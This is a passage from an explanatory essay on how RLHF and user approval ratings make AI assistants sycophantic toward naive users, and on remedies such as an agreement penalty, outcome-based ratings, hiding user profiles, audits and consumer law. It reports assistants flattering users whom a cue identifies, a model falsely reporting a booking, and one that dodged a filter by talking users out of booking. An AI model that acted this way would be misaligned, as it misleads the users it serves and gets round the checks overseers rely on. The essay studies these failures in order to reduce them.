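*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief that the user has expressed. The aim is to keep agreement from becoming more common than it was in the starting policy while changing the rest of the training result as little as possible. The paper proves that one penalty does this for each prompt. With β as the weight on staying close to the starting policy, it is

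λ = β × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

or zero if that is negative. As before, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average training weights of answers that agree and answers that correct.

Suppose a detector treats the restaurant user's confidence in the plan as a false belief. Among users who show the cue, encouragement earns 0.21 more approval than a warning, so the penalty is 0.21. In effect it lowers *G* and raises *L* by the same amount, and exploitation pays only if

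*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > λ.

Since the penalty doesn't depend on who is asking, a large enough one works even against a perfect cue.

Setting a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. A single penalty can miss targeting. Suppose the starting policy encourages 2% of all restaurant users, and training reduces that to almost nothing among those who don't show the cue. The 2.8% of users who do show it could then receive encouragement 72% of the time without raising the average. A developer who uses a single penalty should therefore also check agreement within groups.

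The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the paper acknowledges that neutral wording is hard to tell from soft endorsement and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The paper did not test the penalty, but it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy. The penalty also would not discourage a model from falsely reporting that a flight is booked, because the user has expressed no belief to agree with.

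Developers can reduce the same bias earlier, in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues advise checking preference data by the validity of the user's claim, the subject and the user's openness, then reweighting it so that it doesn't favor agreement where a correction is needed. The right weights will differ between datasets. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreeable answers grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

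### Rating advice after the outcome

Asking people to rate advice once they know how it turned out changes *G*. If naive users, asked a year later, approve of encouragement 15% of the time and of a warning 60% of the time, *G* is the difference between those rates, −0.45, instead of 0.6. Exploiting naive users then doesn't raise average approval, however accurately a cue identifies them.

A developer needs to collect only some ratings late. If a share *d* of naive users' ratings come after the outcome, the average gain from exploiting them is 0.6 − 1.05*d*. Exploitation stops raising average approval when *d* exceeds about 31% with the 65% cue, or 57% with a perfect cue.

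Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome, which avoided the wait and the risk to real people. After each conversation with their shopping assistant, a language model predicted what the customer would buy and whether the product met the requirement, then rated the service based on the result. The assistant's claims could influence the purchase but not the facts about the product, so exaggeration no longer earned a better rating.

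Training on simulated outcomes also helped real shoppers. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 23% with the assistant trained this way and 64% with the one trained on immediate ratings. Although the training covered only shopping, it also raised the model's average score on a public test of false statements from 0.44 to 0.50. Training on immediate ratings lowered the score to 0.43.

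A table of facts makes it easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. Nobody can reliably simulate how a quarrel would have turned out if the user had apologized. Delayed ratings from real users are flawed too, because the people hurt most by the advice may have stopped using the service, some users never discover the harm, and luck can make bad advice look good.

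Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer quick ratings. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward smooth interactions that keep users engaged.

### Hiding who is asking

Withholding a user's identity and history lowers *p*. If the cue appears only in a stored profile, removing the profile lowers *p* from 65% to the naive share of 2%, and the sophisticated majority protects everyone again. The developer can hide the profile from the assistant, or hide it only from the reward model so that training doesn't reward the assistant for treating profiles differently.

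Withholding user profiles from a model gives incomplete protection because users also reveal what they are like in conversation. The models that Williams and colleagues trained could tell users apart after two messages, even without a profile. Some assistants also become more agreeable in any long conversation. Jain and colleagues found that synthetic conversations unrelated to the user increased overly agreeable advice by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

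Hiding the profile can also make an assistant less helpful. An assistant that doesn't know a user is vegan may recommend an unsuitable recipe, and one that doesn't know a student's income may leave out the Pell Grant. Hiding the profile may also make the assistant a less candid adviser. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with and without information about the user. Models with the information generally offered more emotional validation. They also challenged users' assumptions more when acting as advisers, but gave up their own position more often under pressure when acting as social peers.

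A developer could limit a user's profile to facts that change what a good answer is, such as a diet or an allergy, and remove descriptions of personality or deference. The developer could also withhold the profile when the assistant plays a companion or the user asks about a personal conflict. No one has directly tested whether either approach reduces exploitation of naive users.

### Auditing the groups that training can see

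An audit doesn't change any of the quantities itself, but it can show a developer that one of the other remedies is needed. It has to use conversations like those in training, with the same user profiles and histories, because a policy that targets certain users behaves well when the cue that identifies them is missing.

In an earlier example, a trained policy encouraged 54% of restaurant users who showed the cue and almost nobody else. These bad answers made up about 1.5% of all restaurant conversations, so a random sample of 200 would contain about three, which could pass for scattered errors. If the developer sorts the sample by the cue, all three fall into the same group of five or six conversations.

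Sorting users by age, sex or ethnicity may not reveal the pattern. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that the same answer can harm one person and not another in the same demographic group, because they interpret it differently. A developer could instead ask the model each question twice, with and without the user's profile, and have people check the answers that change most. This finds cues that nobody thought of in advance, but the reviewers still have to judge whether a changed answer suits the user better or exploits them.

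### Taking user ratings out of the reward

Leaving ratings out of the reward removes *G* and *L* altogether, at the cost of the useful complaints described earlier. A compromise is to give ratings a weight *v* and an independent judgment of quality the rest. If the exploitative answer scores *H* lower on quality, exploitation with a perfect cue pays only if

*vG* > (1 − *v*)*H*.

With *G* = 0.6 and *H* = 0.3, ratings can have up to a third of the weight. But if the judge does not detect the harm, *H* is zero and any weight on ratings is too much. Williams and colleagues found that safety data and judge filters missed enough harmful behavior that their models remained harmful.

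A replacement for user approval can also bring back flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using a language model as the judge. The grading instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony, which the researchers had picked as likely to favor sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that played those values down.

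Some rewards can be computed without a judge. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer the same true-or-false question several times and predict what its other answers would be. They rewarded accurate predictions and answers that turned out to be more common than predicted. Under their assumptions, an answer that follows the user's opinion receives a lower reward than an honest one. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The reward encourages the model to report what it believes, which may be wrong, and the main test covered only questions with two possible answers.

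Removing the thumbs buttons doesn't by itself keep users' reactions out of training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that trains a model using the user's next message. If the user complains that they had asked for only yes or no, the method reduces the probability of the words that the model would have been less likely to write had it seen the complaint. In the same way, a complaint that the model should be more supportive could teach it to flatter.

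### Why telling people often fails

Regulators often begin by requiring companies to disclose more to customers. Heidhues and Kőszegi report that education campaigns often have little or no effect. One reason is that disclosure usually describes the product, while many customers misjudge their own behavior. They cite a proposal by Bar-Gill and Ferrari to tell each credit card customer how often they have paid late. An assistant could similarly show a user how often it has recently agreed with them about personal conflicts.

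Successful education can hurt the people it doesn't reach, as with the hotel, whose remaining naive guests pay more when there are fewer of them. For an assistant with a pooled policy, education lowers α, so even users who remain naive receive less flattery, but under a targeted policy with a reliable cue they receive as much as before. A company has little reason to educate users if doing so gains it no customers, as in the curse of debiasing.

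Companies can also adapt to a published measure. Mexico's regulator combined two fees on retirement funds into one index to help workers compare the funds. The funds rearranged their fees so that the index fell while their revenue rose. A public sycophancy score could fail similarly if developers trained assistants on the questions it covers but didn't change how the assistants treat users with long histories.

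### When limits work better

Product safety laws go further than disclosure. A regulator could require a label on cribs that endanger babies, but banning them works better, because almost nobody would knowingly choose one. Heidhues and Kőszegi similarly argue that limiting a contract feature raises welfare if the feature causes many mistakes and has little other purpose. American limits on credit card fees, which saved cardholders billions of dollars, fit this description.

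In the model of small doses, a limit on flattery would mainly affect targeted policies. With 2% naive users, the best strength of flattery was 0.022 for a pooled policy and 0.71 for users who showed the cue. A cap of 0.1 would not change the pooled policy, but it would remove 86% of the flattery aimed at users who showed the cue. Nobody can measure flattery this precisely, so real limits would have to name specific behavior. For example, they could require an assistant to report a failed booking or forbid it from urging a user to stop taking prescribed medicine.

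Rules can also change what sellers earn from customers' mistakes. American mortgage brokers' fees may depend on the size of a loan but not on its terms, which removes a reason to recommend a worse loan. Debt settlement companies are not allowed to charge for services they haven't yet provided. An equivalent rule for AI assistants would forbid training them on users' immediate approval of advice about health or money.

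One objection to such limits is that sophisticated customers lose their cross-subsidy, although this matters less for an assistant, since training gives them none. Firms may also respond to a limit by inventing new hidden fees, much as one model learned to talk users out of booking once a filter blocked its false claims of success. A cap on an ordinary price can also backfire, as in the example of the two television shops. Heidhues and Kőszegi therefore recommend limiting only secondary features, which lets customers focus on the main price.

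Limits may be unpopular even with those they protect. In a model by Warren and Wood, naive customers join sophisticated ones in opposing a limit because they think they are sophisticated too. Heidhues and Kőszegi reply that regulators often act without a vote and that some citizens care about other people's welfare.

### Average and vulnerable consumers in law

European consumer law has a close parallel to the difference between pooled and targeted policies. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 normally judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case about the lender Compass Banca, that this average consumer can still have cognitive biases. Even so, a practice that misleads only 2% of people may pass the test, just as it may leave an average rating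 unchanged.

The directive has a stricter standard for vulnerable consumers. It judges a practice by its effect on the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behavior, the group is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this. This resembles replacing α with *p*. Credulity is close to naivety, but people who are naive only about their own quarrels hardly form a clearly identifiable group. The directive also covers only decisions connected with a commercial transaction. The European Commission interprets this broadly and includes the decision to continue using a service, but a decision to break with a sister would probably not count.

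The EU's AI Act has banned some exploitation of vulnerable people since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, materially distort that person's behavior, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require intent, so a company can't defend itself by showing that the exploit arose in training without anyone planning it. But credulity isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, so the ban might protect a user in severe poverty who receives bad financial advice, but not a financially comfortable user who trusts the assistant too much. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques protects everyone, but it also requires significant harm, which excludes most everyday flattery.

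American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires similar safeguards against suicide and a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

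The reminders disclose that the chatbot is an AI, which most naive users already know. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence on them. An early version of the California bill came closer to limiting what companies optimize. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.
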